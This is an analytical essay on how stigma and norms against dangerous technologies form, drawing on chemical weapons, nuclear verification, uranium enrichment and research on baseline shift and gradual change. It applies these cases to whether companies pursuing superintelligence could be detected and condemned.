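In 2015 the UN Security Council created a body to identify who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. In October 2017 the body held the Syrian government responsible for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun, and the following month Russia vetoed its renewal. Members of the chemical weapons treaty, none of whom has a veto, voted in 2018 to let their own organization attribute attacks in Syria. In January 2023, almost five years after a chlorine attack on the town of Douma killed 43 people, the organization's investigators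 concluded that the Syrian air force had dropped the gas.

Pressure can work without formal attribution. Syria agreed in September 2013 to join the Chemical Weapons Convention and give up its declared stockpile, although there was no official finding about who had attacked Ghouta. But Syria was under threat of American air strikes, so it is hard to say how much stigma contributed.

Attackers can also plant false evidence about who they are, which is particularly easy in cyber operations. In February 2018, hackers disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea with software that contained decoy traces of code associated with North Korea. American prosecutors charged Russian military intelligence officers more than two and a half years later, and the Russian government denied involvement.

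Without good evidence, suspicion tends to fall on those who already have a bad name. Apartheid South Africa was at first the most widely discussed suspect for the Vela flash. Burr and Cohen (2016), in *New Evidence on 22 September 1979 Vela Event*, note that American nuclear intelligence specialists already thought South Africa lacked the expertise for such a small explosion. Burr and Cohen consider an Israeli test more likely, possibly with South African help, but acknowledge that no direct evidence ties either country to the flash. In his diary for the day of the flash, President Jimmy Carter listed the possibilities as "either South Africa, Israel using a ship at sea, or nothing".

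### Working out the purpose

Sometimes outsiders know exactly what a government is doing and still disagree about whether it is wrong, as can happen with uranium enrichment. Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most nuclear power stations need fuel with 3 to 5%, and bombs generally use about 90%. The same centrifuges can produce both by spinning uranium gas again and again. Enriching to 5% takes more than half the work of reaching 90%, because most of the effort goes into removing the first large quantities of unwanted uranium.

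Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz became public knowledge in 2002. International inspectors spent years measuring how much uranium it enriched and to what level, and nobody doubted whose plant it was. Iran's leaders said they wanted nuclear energy, which the nonproliferation treaty permits, while American and Israeli officials suspected they wanted at least the option of a bomb. When Iran began enriching to 60% in 2021, far above what power stations use, the peaceful explanation became much harder to believe. Even then, Iran could have been enriching uranium without having decided to build a weapon.

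Negotiators had partly avoided the problem in 2015, when Iran agreed for a time to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%. Inspectors could check the enrichment level without knowing anybody's intentions. The chemical weapons treaty relies more directly on purpose, since it allows many toxic chemicals for peaceful uses. Purpose also mattered in judging the Sverdlovsk anthrax release, because the biological weapons treaty permits defensive research. Even after accepting that the anthrax came from the laboratory, Meselson estimated that less than a gram had escaped and thought a defensive programme could explain it. American experts thought the release involved pounds of anthrax, which would have implied a weapons factory.

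### How likely is an accusation to be true?

Bayes' rule is a formula for calculating how far evidence should change a belief. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of governments are secretly violating a ban, and that a detection system flags 95% of violators and 1% of innocent governments. Out of 10,000 governments, the system would flag 475 of the 500 violators and 95 of the 9,500 innocent ones. An accusation against a flagged government would therefore be 83% likely to be true (475 out of 570).

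Now suppose that the system catches only half of the violators and gives a false alarm for 20% of innocent governments. It would correctly accuse 250 governments and falsely accuse 1,900. An accusation would then be only 12% likely to be true. The general formula is:

probability of guilt = (hit rate × prior) ÷ (hit rate × prior + false alarm rate × (1 − prior))

The prior, meaning the probability of a violation before the alarm, is 5% in both examples. Observers with different priors can reach very different conclusions from the same alarm, even if they all reason correctly. An ally may have good grounds for a prior of 1%, and a rival for a prior of 30%.

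| Observer's belief before the alarm | After an alarm from the reliable system | After an alarm from the unreliable system |
|---|---|---|
| Ally: 1% | 49% | 2% |
| Neutral government: 5% | 83% | 12% |
| Rival: 30% | 98% | 52% |

With the unreliable system, the ally can in good faith dismiss an accusation that the rival sincerely believes. The accused can plausibly deny everything, and supporters with selfish reasons to excuse it can cite the honest doubters to justify themselves. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Germ Lab Caused Epidemic in '79* (1992) recalls that after the United States made its accusation about Sverdlovsk, some of its allies criticized the evidence as thin. The accusation was true, but their criticism was reasonable given what they knew.

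Real observers also have political interests. Carter had brokered a peace treaty between Egypt and Israel six months before the Vela satellite recorded its flash. Burr and Cohen argue that admitting Israel had tested a bomb could have wrecked the treaty, and that American law would have called for sanctions against Israel. A senior official told Leonard Weiss, a Senate adviser, that his reputation would be destroyed if he kept calling the event a nuclear test. Clear evidence of an Israeli test would have forced the administration to choose between condemning it and protecting the treaty, but the ambiguous signal let it avoid that choice.

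An unreliable system also does little to clear the innocent, because the absence of an alarm lowers the probability of a violation only from 5% to about 3%. The United States ended its offensive biological weapons programme in 1969 and later let Soviet officials visit its former laboratories. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, reports that the head of the delegation complained of a superficial visit. The Soviet security service kept telling its own weapons scientists that the American programme continued. Some of this was propaganda, but a short tour couldn't have disproved the claim.

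More recently, an accusation that nobody could verify has strained the norm against nuclear testing. In February 2026 the United States accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. The CTBTO's network had recorded two tiny shocks twelve seconds apart that day, but they were much too small for the organization to establish their cause. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that a Norwegian seismology institute could neither confirm nor refute the charge. It also explains that a country can muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. In a salt dome this has made a test look about 70 times smaller, though the effect is weaker in hard rock like that at the Chinese site.

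China called the accusation a pretext. President Trump had already said that the United States would resume testing "on an equal basis" with other countries, so an unproven Chinese violation could give it an excuse to do so. The test ban treaty allows on-site inspections only once it is in force. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) points out that the United States is one of nine countries whose failure to ratify the treaty has kept it from taking effect.

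### What outsiders can find out about AI

In 1949, air filters caught radioactive dust from the first Soviet atomic test, which gave evidence of the bomb to senior American officials, some of whom had not wanted to believe in it. An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point, the American military academy, compares the first atomic bomb with the first superintelligence and argues that there is unlikely to be an equivalent way to detect the latter. Rival governments may not know when someone has reached superintelligence, and people may be slow to accept that it exists. The article cites the shock over cheap, capable models from the Chinese company DeepSeek as a sign of how badly outsiders can misjudge a competitor's progress.

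Satellite images can show a large AI data centre under construction, and its power lines and cooling equipment give a rough idea of how many chips it will hold. The images do not show whether those chips are training a more capable model or answering customers' questions. This makes a data centre more like an enrichment plant, which can produce fuel for reactors or material for bombs, than like a nuclear test.

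Sales and export records can show who bought the chips, which is useful because only a few companies make the most advanced ones. But buyers can smuggle chips or rent computing power in another country, and sales records don't show what someone later computes. Checking compliance with any limit on the size of a training run would therefore require evidence from inside the data centre or from the company.

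Employees know far more than outsiders, and most of what outsiders have learned about Biopreparat came from people who worked there. That is a hopeful precedent for anyone relying on whistleblowers, but the first senior scientist did not defect until the treaty was about seventeen years old. Zilinskas adds that even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearance to know about decisions at the top. Similarly, an AI engineer may know that a training run went well without knowing what the company's leaders plan to do with the result.

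Published models are the easiest evidence to check, because anyone can test them. They show roughly what a company could do some months earlier. Outsiders would most want to know about a company's progress if it kept its best model for its own research, but they would then have to guess from its weaker published models.

Attribution is probably less of a problem, at least for the largest projects. Few organizations can pay for them, and their data centres have owners and addresses. It would be harder to establish who had stolen a model, or trained one on rented or smuggled chips. The difficulty that Keck and Sikkink identified also applies here. If superintelligence came from many small improvements by thousands of people at several companies, outsiders could know all their names and still be unable to say whose act was wrong.

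Intent may be easier to establish for AI than it was for uranium enrichment. Iran's leaders always denied wanting a bomb, whereas Alibaba's chief executive has announced a roadmap to superintelligence. Campaigners who object to the attempt itself can often prove a company's aim from its public statements, without satellites or defectors, long before they can tell how close the company is to achieving it.

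A norm that relied on executives' statements about their ambitions would still stigmatize some of the wrong companies. Executives have reason to exaggerate, because ambitious plans attract investors and talented staff. A company with a grand roadmap and mediocre models would incur more stigma than a quieter competitor that was much further ahead.

Executives may also speak freely about pursuing superintelligence only because the aim is not yet disgraceful. In February 1938 the Soviet marshal Kliment Voroshilov publicly declared that his country was "fully prepared" to use poison gas and germ weapons against enemies who used them first. According to Zilinskas, the civilian leadership thought this grossly indiscreet, because it wanted the world to think that only capitalist countries had such weapons. After the 1972 treaty Soviet officials denied having an offensive programme. If campaigners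 made superintelligence shameful, companies could likewise stop announcing that they aim to build it. Their earlier announcements would remain on record, but outsiders would have to infer current aims from buildings, chips and whatever employees were willing to tell them.

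## Why does gradual change draw less condemnation than a sudden act?

When change is slow, outsiders can have all the evidence they need and still not object. Suppose a factory discharges slightly more waste into a river every year. The villagers downstream may never notice the difference. They may notice it but compare the river only with how it was recently, so this year's water seems about normal. Or they may agree that the river is now disgusting but be unable to say which year's discharge went too far, since each was only slightly larger than the last one they had tolerated.

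The villagers stay quiet in every case, but the remedies differ. Regular water tests would alert people who hadn't noticed the change. People who have got used to the dirt need a reminder of what the river was like thirty years ago. Neither would help people who already know the river has got dirtier but haven't agreed on how much pollution is too much.

### Slow changes are hard to see

Weather varies so much from year to year that a small trend is hard to notice. In *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, Liu, Snell and colleagues (2025) cite a survey in which many Floridians could not detect temperature increases over five years. The researchers tested whether people would take a trend more seriously if they saw it as a series of events that either happened or didn't.

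The researchers recruited 799 Americans online and told them about Townsville, a fictional town with cold winters and skating on the lake. They randomly showed each person a graph of either the average winter temperature each year from 1939 to 2019 or only whether the lake had frozen completely in each of those years. The graphs came in 18 pairs, and both graphs in a pair had an equally strong trend. Participants then rated how much climate change had affected the town, from 1 to 10.

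Among the 766 people kept in the analysis, those who saw the lake record gave an average rating of 7.5, and those who saw temperatures gave 6.6. This is a modest difference (Cohen's d = 0.40). If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random person from the lake group would give a higher rating than a random person from the temperature group about 61% of the time. The lake group also perceived a larger change in temperature than the group that saw the temperatures. The result held up with records from five real lakes.

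A further experiment suggests why. Of the people who saw a lake record, 73% thought it contained a sudden shift, compared with 56% of those who saw temperatures. The lake group also agreed more closely about when the shift had happened. Neither kind of graph contained one, because the researchers had built both with a constant rate of change. People who thought they had seen a sudden shift rated the impact of climate change higher.

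Liu and colleagues then calculated what an ideal statistical reasoner would infer from the same data, and it was also more likely to find shifts in the lake records. A slightly warmer winter can pass for ordinary variation, but because a lake either freezes or doesn't, a run of unfrozen winters looks like a lasting change.

This supports the discreteness hypothesis, because the same gradual process made a stronger impression when people saw it as a series of events. Some of the effect may come from the thought of losing the skating. When the researchers replaced "froze" with a dry label about temperature, the wording mattered where the trend was unclear but had little effect where it was obvious. The bigger limitation is that participants saw eighty years of data in about two minutes and rated harm, not blame, so the experiment can't show whether they would have condemned anyone for the warming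 or whether the impression would have lasted.

*Record-breaking heat days disproportionately influence heat perceptions* (Hyde and Albarracín, 2023) provides some real-world evidence by matching US survey answers to local weather in 2022. People were more likely to think that excessive heat was getting worse with each day that broke their county's heat record, even after accounting for average temperatures and the number of very hot days. Nobody can feel the difference between a record day and one that narrowly misses the record. Sixteen record days were associated with a difference in opinion about as large as that between the average Democrat and a political independent. The association was stronger among people who were more sceptical of climate science. These are correlations, but they suggest that a gradual process can provoke some of the reaction a discrete act does if it keeps producing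 events with dates.

### Getting used to it

People can also notice a change and stop finding it strange. In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, Moore, Obradovich and Lehner (2019) measured how fast this happens with the weather, using 2.18 billion geolocated Twitter posts from March 2014 to November 2016. People posted more about the weather when it was unusual for the place and time of year, but they posted less about it if the same unusual weather came back year after year.

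*Tweets show how we normalize a changing climate* (Hosansky, 2019) reports that people based their idea of normal temperatures on roughly the previous two to eight years. From this, Moore and colleagues projected that temperatures might never seem very remarkable this century, however far they rose, because people's idea of normal would rise too.

According to *The linguistic and emotional effects of weather on UK social media users*, though, the Twitter study found no matching decline in negative feeling, so people still disliked the weather after they had stopped remarking on it. This is mildly encouraging for anyone trying to build a norm, because a campaign may be able to revive an objection that people have merely stopped voicing.

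Experts who measure a danger for a living can get used to it too. The sociologist Diane Vaughan showed how in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the Challenger disaster. The American space shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board, after rubber rings that sealed a joint in one of its booster rockets failed to hold back hot gas.

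Engineers had first found a ring damaged by hot gas in 1981, after the shuttle's second flight, though the design assumed this would never happen. They worked out that a ring could lose considerably more material and still seal the joint, and judged the damage acceptable. When later flights came back with worse damage, the engineers compared it with what earlier flights had survived. Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance, in which a group comes to accept departures from its own standards because each one resembles the last and nothing terrible has followed.

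Vaughan concluded that managers had mostly followed the safety rules, though she had expected to find that they knowingly broke them. The rules required them to judge whether the risk was acceptable, and what they considered acceptable had changed. Engineers noticed the damage and documented it flight after flight, and one warned in a July 1985 memo that it could lead to a catastrophe.

The strongest objection came on the eve of the launch, when the forecast was far colder than for any earlier flight. Engineers at the booster manufacturer advised against launching, but their managers overruled them after NASA officials challenged the evidence. This timing is what one would expect if the engineers had been judging each flight by the previous ones. Still, this is a single case, and it drew attention because it ended in disaster. Engineers often relax a limit after studying it, and usually nothing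 goes wrong.

Baselines also shift as one generation replaces another, even if no individual gets used to the change. The fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly argued in 1995 that each generation of fisheries scientists takes the fish stocks at the start of its career as normal, so nobody registers the full decline.

### Where to object

Even if everyone notices the change and remembers how things used to be, they still have to decide when to object. An old Greek puzzle shows why this is difficult. One grain of sand is not a heap, and adding a single grain never turns something that isn't a heap into one. Repeating this step leads to the absurd conclusion that no amount of sand is a heap.

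Philosophers disagree about where the argument goes wrong. Some think that a heap begins at an exact number of grains, though nobody can know which. Others think that in borderline cases it is neither true nor false that the sand is a heap. Hardly anyone concludes that there are no heaps. Similarly, the lack of a natural boundary between acceptable and unacceptable AI systems would not mean that all of them are acceptable. But anyone who proposes a limit will face a version of Schelling's question about why ten nuclear weapons and not eleven, and there may be no good answer.

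An opponent can exploit this by taking steps so small that no single one seems worth a fight. Schelling describes this method, known as salami tactics, in *Arms and Influence*. In his example, a parent tells a child to stay out of the water, and the child sits on the bank with both feet in it. If the parent allows that, the child stands up, then wades about, then goes a little deeper, and before long the parent is worrying about how far out the child is swimming. Unlike in the heap example, someone chooses the size of each step.

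Schelling's example had a bright line between dry feet and wet ones. The parent didn't enforce it, because wet feet do no harm and making a scene about them would look ridiculous. Gradual processes are generally hard to oppose because the clearest place to object is often at the start, when there is least to object to. "No AI at all" would be as clear a rule as "no nuclear weapons", but few people would accept it to prevent something that might come much later.

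Iran's uranium enrichment shows that being able to observe a gradual change does little to strengthen the response to it. In 2019, a year after the United States left the nuclear agreement, Iran broke the agreed limit by enriching to about 4.5%. It went to 20% in January 2021 and to 60% that April. Inspectors promptly reported each increase and other governments protested, but each was a limited step from the one before, and none produced a bomb. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian enrichment plants in June 2025, four years after the move to 60%.

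People can resist gradual change by objecting to an early step because of what it may lead to. Anderson, Ruisch and Pizarro (2023), in *On the Highway to Hell*, find that observers expect someone who has committed one immoral act to go on to worse ones. Anderson (2025), in *And the next thing you know*, describes the slippery-slope arguments that people build on such expectations, in which a fairly innocuous act now brings about something worse later. Such an argument is an accurate prediction when someone is using salami tactics, though it is a fallacy, as logic textbooks often treat it, when nothing connects the steps.

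The other defence is to choose a step that can be dated and forbid it. Campaigners do this when they oppose new coal plants instead of arguing about each additional tonne of carbon dioxide. The line this draws can be arbitrary, like the parallels of latitude that Schelling thought could serve as limits in war.

### Do onlookers excuse wrongdoing that grows slowly?

None of the evidence so far directly compares how people judge someone who goes wrong gradually and someone who goes wrong suddenly. A well-known set of experiments made that comparison, but it is no longer safe to rely on.

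In the first study of *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009), 76 people acted as watchdogs. They looked at photographs of a jar of pennies, each with an estimate of how much money was in it, and approved or rejected the estimate. To approve one, they had to sign a statement that they honestly believed it was accurate to within 10%. They earned 4% of every estimate they approved, but faced a one-in-ten chance of a check, with a $5 fine if the estimate was too far off.

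The jar always held about ten dollars. For half the participants, the estimates were accurate for ten rounds and then jumped to about fourteen dollars. For the other half, they rose by roughly 40 cents a round and reached fourteen dollars at the same point. Both groups judged identical estimates in the last six rounds. The reported approval rate was 52% after the gradual rise and 24% after the jump. In a second study of 74 people, the reported rates were 43% and 12% over two rounds.

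If these figures were sound, they would be close to the evidence the discreteness hypothesis needs. *Many Co-Authors*, a project in which Francesca Gino's co-authors state where their data came from, gives reasons to doubt them. Max Bazerman reported that Gino had been involved in collecting the data for all four studies in the paper, and that he had never had the raw data and lacked the data needed to reproduce the results. In February 2025 he added that a direct replication of a representative study, in which he took part, had not confirmed the original result, and that he no longer stood by the paper's claims. FORRT's *Failed replications*, a list of findings that have not held up, records one failed attempt, which may be the same one.

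Simmons and his fellow bloggers also alerted Harvard to evidence of fraud in four other studies that Gino had co-authored (Simmons, 2024, *Harvard’s Gino Report Reveals How A Dataset Was Altered*). Harvard investigated and revoked Gino's tenure in 2025. Gino denies misconduct and sued the university. A judge dismissed all eight of her claims on 2 November 2026 but did not decide whether she had committed research misconduct (Chavez, 2026, *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino’s Claims, Averting Trial*). Later that month Gino asked the judge to reconsider one of the claims (Chavez and Devine Guzmán, 2026, *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling*).

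The papers in that dispute appeared in 2012, 2014, 2015 and 2020, so the penny-jar paper is not one of them. The failed replication and the missing data are better reasons to set it aside than accusations about other papers. They mean we can't use this experiment to determine whether people judge gradual wrongdoing less harshly than sudden wrongdoing, but they aren't evidence that people judge both equally harshly.

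Other experiments study wrongdoers instead of watchdogs, and their results conflict. Welsh, Ordóñez and colleagues (2015), in *The slippery slope*, gave people chances to cheat and used hidden codes on the worksheets to identify who did. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect* reports that people cheated at twice the rate when the opportunities started small and grew. The researchers attribute this to moral disengagement, in which people persuade themselves that their usual standards don't apply to what they are doing.

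Nils Köbis and colleagues found the opposite for bribery in 2017. PsyPost's *When ‘golden opportunity’ to bribe arises, it’s hard to pass up* (2017) describes their four studies, in which people were more likely to commit serious corruption when the chance came suddenly than when they reached it through smaller corrupt acts. This may be because a single large bribe requires only one decision to do wrong, while the gradual route requires several and gives people more chances to stop. Jacobs's *We Don’t Gradually Glide Into Corrupt Behavior* presents the result as a challenge to the whole slippery-slope idea.

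That goes too far, since Köbis's team studied people offering bribes, not the public that might condemn them. But their findings count against any general rule that people adopt bad behaviour more easily gradually than all at once. A government could find one quick attempt to build superintelligence easier to justify to itself than years of small evasions, even if the quick attempt would cause more outrage abroad.

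### Standards can become stricter too

Baselines can also drift towards strictness. David Levari and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment*, showed people a long series of dots ranging from very purple to very blue and asked whether each was blue. As the researchers made blue dots rarer, people began to call some dots blue that they had earlier called purple. The same happened with more serious judgements. When threatening faces became rare, people began to see neutral faces as threatening, and when unethical research proposals became rare, they rejected proposals they would earlier have allowed. Warning people about the effect or paying them to resist it didn't eliminate it.

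This may partly explain why a successful norm often keeps expanding. Once flagrant offences are rare, milder ones stand out. If the effect also works in reverse, moderately alarming AI systems would seem less worth mentioning as the number of alarming systems grows.

Rarity can also have the opposite effect, however. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* points out that people searching for something rare usually become less ready to say that they have found it. This is a serious problem in airport baggage checks and cancer screening, where well under 1% of cases contain what the screener is looking for (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026, *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*). The direction of the shift can depend on whether people get feedback on each answer. Levari's participants did not, and people making moral judgements seldom do, so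 his result is probably the better guide to them. But moral judgements outside a laboratory also respond to argument, loyalty and other people's opinions.

### Why speed matters

A simple model shows what a moving baseline does to alarm. Suppose that AI capability rises by g points a year and that an observer compares it with a baseline, meaning the level that currently seems normal. Each year the observer gets partly used to the new level, and the baseline closes a fraction λ (lambda) of the gap. The observer becomes alarmed only if the gap exceeds a threshold T. The gap changes from year to year like this:

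new gap = (1 − λ) × old gap + g

If g stays constant, the gap stops growing once the observer gets used to a full year's progress each year. At that point λ × gap = g, so the gap settles at g/λ.

The table uses invented values of λ = 0.5 and T = 25. It starts from a gap of zero and compares steady progress of 10 points a year, steady progress of 15 points a year, and a single leap of 30 points followed by no progress.

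| Year | Gap at 10 points a year | Gap at 15 points a year | Gap after one leap of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 30 |
| 2 | 15 | 22.5 | 15 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 26.3 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 18.8 | 28.1 | 3.8 |
| In the long run | 20 | 30 | 0 |

If capability rises by 10 points a year, the gap never passes 20 and the observer is never alarmed, even after a century and a total rise of 1,000 points. At 15 points a year, alarm begins in the third year, after a total rise of only 45. Alarm therefore depends on whether the yearly rise exceeds λ × T, here 12.5 points, rather than on the total change. A developer who knew that figure could use salami tactics indefinitely by staying just below it.

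The leap of 30 points causes alarm, but the same rise spread over three years causes none. The alarm lasts only a year, because the observer gets used to leaps too. If campaigners want a shocking event to produce a lasting norm, they have to get the rule written down while people are still shocked.

Whether a steady rise alarms people depends partly on how fast they adjust to it. The settled gap equals 1/λ years of progress, so an observer with λ = 0.5 is in effect comparing today's AI with the AI of two years ago. If people adjusted to AI as slowly as they seem to adjust to weather, over about five years, λ would be about 0.2, and any steady rise of more than 5 points a year would eventually alarm them. Nobody has measured λ for AI, though the polling on superintelligence suggests that Americans have not got used to everything about AI.

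The model leaves out a lot, including blame, which stigma requires in addition to alarm. One accident with visible victims might also cause an outcry, however slow the change. And some standards hardly move. If λ is zero, the gap keeps growing, and even very slow progress eventually crosses the threshold. The Challenger engineers reinterpreted their written standard, but a written limit can work this way if people keep measuring against it and don't revise it whenever someone comes close.

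Public alarm may not slow AI down for long, because the slowdown itself can end the alarm. Suppose capability has been rising by 15 points a year for a long time, and an alarmed public forces developers to slow to 10. Within a year the gap falls from 30 to 25, which is no longer above the threshold, and the pressure for the slowdown disappears while capability is still rising.

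## How can a technology be condemned when everyone uses it?

People decide what is normal partly by remembering how things used to be and partly by looking at what everyone else does. Cars show how much common use can protect a technology from condemnation. They kill people every day, but driving isn't considered disgraceful. Most people who might object also drive, so they would be accusing themselves and their friends. Many would lose their jobs if they gave up their cars. The deaths look like a by-product of the transport system, which on Keck and Sikkink's account makes them hard to campaign against. Defenders of cars can also point to beneficial uses, such as ambulances.

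People in many countries consider drunk driving disgraceful, even though drunk drivers use the same cars and roads as everyone else. Wide use seems to protect a technology as a whole from condemnation better than it protects each way of using it.

### Does common behaviour seem more acceptable?

There is good evidence that people judge common behaviour more leniently. *The Role of a "Common Is Moral" Heuristic* (Lindstrom, Jangard and colleagues, 2018) reports nine experiments that varied how common selfish and altruistic behaviour was. Participants judged both kinds of behaviour more moral and less deserving of punishment when that behaviour was common.

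Surveys show the same pattern. In *The common-is-moral association is stronger among less religious people*, more than 35,000 people in 31 countries rated eight questionable behaviours, such as cheating on taxes, and those who thought a behaviour was frequent tended to think it more justified. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* reports a correlation of 0.84 (1 would be a perfect match) between how common and how appropriate people thought 150 everyday behaviours were. Surveys can't show which comes first, since people also do more of what they already find acceptable. The experiments by Lindstrom and colleagues are better evidence that commonness itself makes people lenient, because the researchers controlled how common a behaviour was.

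It is less clear whether people's own convictions change. *People Update Their Injunctive Norm and Moral Beliefs* (Deutchman, Kraft-Todd and colleagues, 2024) reports six studies with 2,671 participants, who gave their opinions before and after being told that either 20% or 80% of people did something. Participants who heard that a behaviour was common thought that other people approved of it more, but their own moral judgements changed only slightly, if at all. Participants changed their minds less about harmful acts, such as stealing or mocking someone, than about unfair or unconventional ones.

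That difference matters because stigma depends on what people expect others to condemn. Someone who privately objects to a popular technology may keep quiet because everyone else seems to approve, and that silence makes approval look even more widespread. Wide use may therefore hide disapproval without removing it. Campaigners may do better by showing that a technology harms people than by calling it unfair. But the participants were reacting to short descriptions online and had nothing to lose by giving their opinions.

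In *Stigmatized Categories and Public Disapproval of Organizations*, Vergne (2012) studied disapproval of arms companies between 1996 and 2007 and found that belonging to several business categories drew attention away from the stigmatized one, an effect Vergne calls stigma dilution. Large AI developers may also benefit from stigma dilution, because they sell tools for office work, medicine and teaching too.

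### Banning a purpose instead of a substance

According to Cole's *The Poison Weapons Taboo*, the !Kung of south-west Africa hunted freely with poisoned arrows but did not use them in war. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention makes a similar distinction for modern industry. Its central rule, the general purpose criterion, forbids toxic chemicals based on their intended use.

The text of the Chemical Weapons Convention, published by its inspectorate, the OPCW, counts all toxic chemicals and their ingredients as weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". It permits four kinds of purpose: peaceful ones such as industry, farming and medicine; protection against toxic chemicals; military purposes that don't rely on poisoning anyone; and law enforcement. Because prohibition is the default, as The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?* stresses, the rule also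 covers poisons that nobody has invented yet.

The wording of the general purpose criterion is useful because it covers any method of delivery, which an earlier rule did not. In 1899 governments meeting at The Hague banned projectiles designed to spread asphyxiating gas. EU Nonproliferation eLearning's *Evolution of the norm against chemical weapons* describes how the German army got round that ban in 1915 by releasing chlorine from cylinders instead of firing shells.

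Inspectors can't see intentions, so the Chemical Weapons Convention also requires the types and quantities of a chemical to fit its stated purpose. A company that says it is making pesticide will struggle to explain why it has ten times as much of an ingredient as it needs. Munitions specifically designed to release toxic chemicals count as chemical weapons even when empty.

To decide what to inspect, governments sorted the most worrying chemicals into three lists, called schedules. Controls generally become looser as peaceful use grows.

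| Chemicals | Peaceful use | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1, such as sarin | Almost none | Production only in small amounts, under strict supervision |
| Schedule 2, such as thiodiglycol, an ingredient of both mustard gas and some inks | Moderate | Declarations, inspections and limits on trade |
| Schedule 3, such as phosgene, a First World War gas that now goes into plastics | Large | Lighter declarations and inspections |
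| Certain unlisted organic chemicals | Large | Declarations above set quantities |
| Chlorine | Over 55 million tonnes a year | No routine declarations or inspections |

Governments must make their first declarations within 30 days of the treaty taking effect for them, according to *Information About the Convention* from India's National Authority CWC. Companies supply much of the information. US Bureau of Industry and Security regulations require them to account for material left over from a reaction as either waste or recycled stock, so they have to explain any that is missing. The treaty also sets numerical limits that inspectors can measure against, as the 2015 cap on Iran's uranium enrichment did. For example, some plants may produce a Schedule 1 chemical as an unavoidable by-product, but only up to 3% of their total output and only if they accept inspection.

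Chlorine is not on any of the treaty's schedules of chemicals. The Trench explains that the quantities are far too large to inspect, and that the negotiators did not expect anyone to use it as a weapon again. Doing so is still illegal, because the treaty states that the schedules do not define chemical weapons. But a government can keep as much chlorine as its waterworks might plausibly need, and outsiders may have nothing to condemn until someone releases it over a town. Even then, as in Syria, they may spend years establishing who did it.

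### How poison gas became disgraceful

The stigma on gas is much older than the general purpose criterion. It took hold after the major armies of the First World War had all used gas, so governments that condemned it in the 1920s were condemning something they or their allies had done. In *The World's Red Line*, Richard Price (2013) notes that soldiers increasingly, if grudgingly, accepted gas as they grew familiar with it. In 1926 the American Legion, a veterans' organization, called it "one of the most humane weapons of warfare".

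Price thinks luck had a lot to do with what followed. The delegates at The Hague in 1899 wanted to agree on something, and gas shells were easy to give up because nobody had them yet. Their ban failed in the war, but later diplomats could present new bans as a return to an old rule. Supporters of gas weapons then accidentally increased demand for a ban by exaggerating the weapons' danger. According to Price and Tannenwald in *Norms and Deterrence*, the chemical industry and gas warfare lobbies in Britain and the United States did this to win tariffs and save chemical warfare departments from closure. In *A genealogy of the chemical weapons taboo*, Price (1995) cites a 1921 New York Times headline, based on reports from the US Chemical Warfare Service, about a poison that killed anyone touched by three drops.

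At a conference in Washington in 1921 and 1922, a committee of experts unanimously advised governments to treat gas like other weapons and forbid its use only against cities and other large groups of civilians. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, pushed through a complete ban on first use instead. Delegates accepted the ban partly because they thought it was neither new nor important. The resulting treaty never took effect, but its clause on gas became the basis of the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of gas in war.

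The Second World War strengthened the taboo. Price believes that Hitler held back from using gas on the battlefield largely for fear of retaliation. But American senators discussing Iraq's gas attacks of the 1980s later remarked that even Hitler hadn't used it. Civilians got used to conventional bombing but had no chance to get used to gas, so it still seemed like a frightening new weapon. By contrast, people become more familiar with AI every day.

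The excuses governments made also suggest that the taboo grew stronger. In the First World War, Germany openly defended chlorine as no crueller than artillery. Iraq did not admit to using gas until the last year of its war with Iran, and then pleaded self-defence while claiming to support the general rule against it. In Syria in 2013, both sides denied using it. In *Taboo or Not Taboo*, Price (2013) takes these denials as a sign that gas had become unacceptable for anyone who wanted to be recognised as a legitimate government.

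Power and interest also played a part. When Italy gassed Ethiopians in 1935 and 1936, it argued that Ethiopia did not deserve to rank as a civilized nation. More recently, gas has become a weapon of weaker states, so great powers with better weapons lose little by condemning it. But low military value can't fully explain the taboo. During the Second World War, an American general called gas the most promising weapon against Japanese soldiers in caves, yet the United States didn't use it, even though, according to Price and Tannenwald, there was no threat of Japanese retaliation.

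Other scholars put more weight on an ancient horror of poison. Cole points out that the Hindu Laws of Manu forbade poisoned weapons in battle, and that a twelfth-century English monk thought killing with poisoned arrows showed no courage. Moon (2008), in *The development of the norm against the use of poison*, argues that the norm against chemical weapons builds on this older taboo, which associates poison with treachery and invisibility. Price doubts that the aversion is innate and thinks rulers created the taboo to keep a weapon they could not defend against out of struggles for power. The taboo did not stop armies from using gas on a vast scale in the First World War, but it probably helped campaigners afterwards, because they could class gas as poison, which people already found disgraceful.

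### Why police can still use tear gas

The chemical weapons treaty forbids tear gas as a method of warfare but permits it for "law enforcement including domestic riot control purposes". It therefore bans a soldier from firing a canister into an enemy trench but may allow a police officer to fire the same canister into a crowd at home. During the Vietnam War, the United States had also tried to keep such agents outside the taboo by maintaining that using tear gas and defoliants was not chemical warfare.

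According to Lawfare, it is odd that governments face no apparent taboo on using tear gas against their own citizens, where one might most expect it. Wide use plausibly explains part of this, because the governments that would have to condemn the practice have police forces that rely on it. Tear gas is also easier to defend than sarin, whoever uses it, because its effects are usually temporary.

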